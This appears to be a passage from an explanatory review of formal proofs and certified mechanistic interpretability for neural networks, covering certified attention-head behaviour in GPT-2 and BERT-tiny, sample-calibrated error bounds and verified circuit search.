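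This took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks that failed didn't fit the explanation. An earlier explanation by other researchers gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% for all 100. Those researchers had tested it by altering the networks' internal values, and the results had seemed compatible with it. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on a network that the earlier explanation can't fit, and the results still seemed compatible with it.

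Trying to write a proof can therefore expose a gap that other tests miss. But a failed proof doesn't show that the explanation is wrong because, as Wu and colleagues note, the person who turned it into a program may have made some steps more pessimistic than necessary.

### Certifying what an attention head does

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* starts from published explanations of larger models. Many of these describe what an attention head does on individual inputs, and the method checks whether the description still holds when the input vectors change slightly. It can certify that the same token still gets the most attention, that chosen tokens keep at least a given share of the attention, or that the spread of attention stays within set limits.

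For example, earlier work had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 that attend from a repeated name to its first occurrence. On 60 test sentences, one head was certified for all of them at a radius of 0.0005 and for 95% at 0.001. The other was certified for only one sentence at the smaller radius and none at the larger. In a broader test, 70.2% of first-layer cases were certified, and an attack suggested that at most 72.7% could be, so the difference between the two heads is probably real.

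However, stable attention doesn't always mean that a head matters. In a model with 1,218 parameters, trained to spot repeated tokens, one head's attention shifted with the input and the other's was more stable. Removing the more stable head made the model better able to withstand attacks.

The regions are also very small. A radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so a certificate for such a region covers no other text that a user could type.

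The table gives the results for the models' final answers. The last column counts the samples on which an attack failed to change the answer.

| Model | Radius | Samples | Certified | Unchanged by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, sentiment | 0.0005 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| BERT-tiny, sentiment | 0.001 | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| BERT-tiny, sentiment | 0.002 | 100 | 95 | 98 |
| GPT-2, next token | 0.0005 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
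| GPT-2, next token | 0.001 | 50 | 46 | 48 |
| GPT-2, next token | 0.002 | 50 | 20 | 45 |

BERT-tiny takes 0.7 seconds per sample and GPT-2 takes about 20 seconds. A complete verifier would probably need far longer for either, if it could finish at all.

### A bound calibrated on samples

The certificates for the first layer of BERT-tiny and GPT-2 rest on formulas that hold over the whole region, but those for later layers and final answers rely on sampling. To bound the error of its linear approximation in these cases, the method measures how much the network's rates of change vary at 30 sampled points and multiplies the largest value by 1.5. For GPT-2, it also samples 20 points to estimate how far the model's final internal vector can move, which it needs to bound the scores of the roughly 50,000 tokens it doesn't analyse individually.

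The researchers raised the multiplier for GPT-2 to 2.0 after an attack changed the predicted token on two certified samples. They kept it at 1.5 for BERT-tiny, so only 150 of the 450 cases without a false certificate test the new value, and only 115 of those 150 received a certificate.

Such a bound is not a proof, because a few dozen samples can easily miss the point where the error is largest. The region around an input of eight tokens to GPT-2 has 2⁶¹⁴⁴ corners. The researchers nevertheless describe all their certified results as sound, partly because a formula can supply a rigorous limit on the linear approximation's error. But a certificate is sound only if the number it uses is a valid limit, and a larger valid limit doesn't make the sampled estimate valid. On a small four-layer transformer, the rigorous limit was between 75 and about 2,000 times larger than the sampled estimate, even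 after the estimate was multiplied by 1.5. Many of the certificates would probably fail if they used the rigorous limit.

The results could still support a statistical claim. If 115 independent certificates contained no false ones, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 2.6% of such certificates are false. But these 115 come from only 50 samples, and the researchers seem to have used the same samples to choose the multiplier and to test it. The attack may also miss errors, since the final results list no changed answers at a radius of 0.0005, where one of the false certificates was found.

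### Who finds the explanation

The strongest reason to pursue this approach is that nobody has to trust the explanation. In Wu and colleagues' method, the verifier's guarantee never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever explanation it receives. A person, a search program or an untrusted AI system could propose the explanation, and a mistake would only weaken the guarantee. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about this work, Gross presents formal proof as a way to trust an automated system that produces explanations. Proofs based on explanations can also cover every possible input when there are too many to test.

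So far, however, people have found the explanations by hand, for tasks whose correct answers have a short mathematical definition. It took several groups of researchers to explain modular addition and at least three to explain the reorderings. GPT-2 has about 15,000 times as many weights as the models that find the largest number, and "the correct next word" has no short mathematical definition. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the models. An explanation may also leave out too much to be useful in a proof. Even if it accounts for 99% of a model's behaviour, the worst-case effect of the rest could exceed everything the explanation covers in a model with many layers.

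*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* automates part of the search by looking for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that gives nearly the same output when all other components are fixed at constant values. In the small network, over the region where both weighted sums lie in [0.25, 1.25], fixing h2 at 0.75 changes y by at most 0.5, so h1 alone is a valid circuit if we accept an error of 0.5. The basic algorithm starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if a verifier (here α,β-CROWN) proves that the output stays within the allowed error for every input in the region. On image classifiers, the resulting circuits held over whole regions, while those found by sampling could fail after tiny changes to the input.

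Removing components one at a time can stop while the circuit could still be smaller. In the paper's example, a circuit of three components fails if any one of them is removed, but still works if a particular two are removed together. Stronger guarantees that a circuit is as small as possible generally require more queries.

The search doesn't yet lead to shorter proofs. Each query contains the whole network and a copy of the circuit, so the verifier must already be able to handle the network. The short proofs of Gross, Wu and their colleagues also depend on knowing what the components compute, whereas the search only identifies which ones matter.
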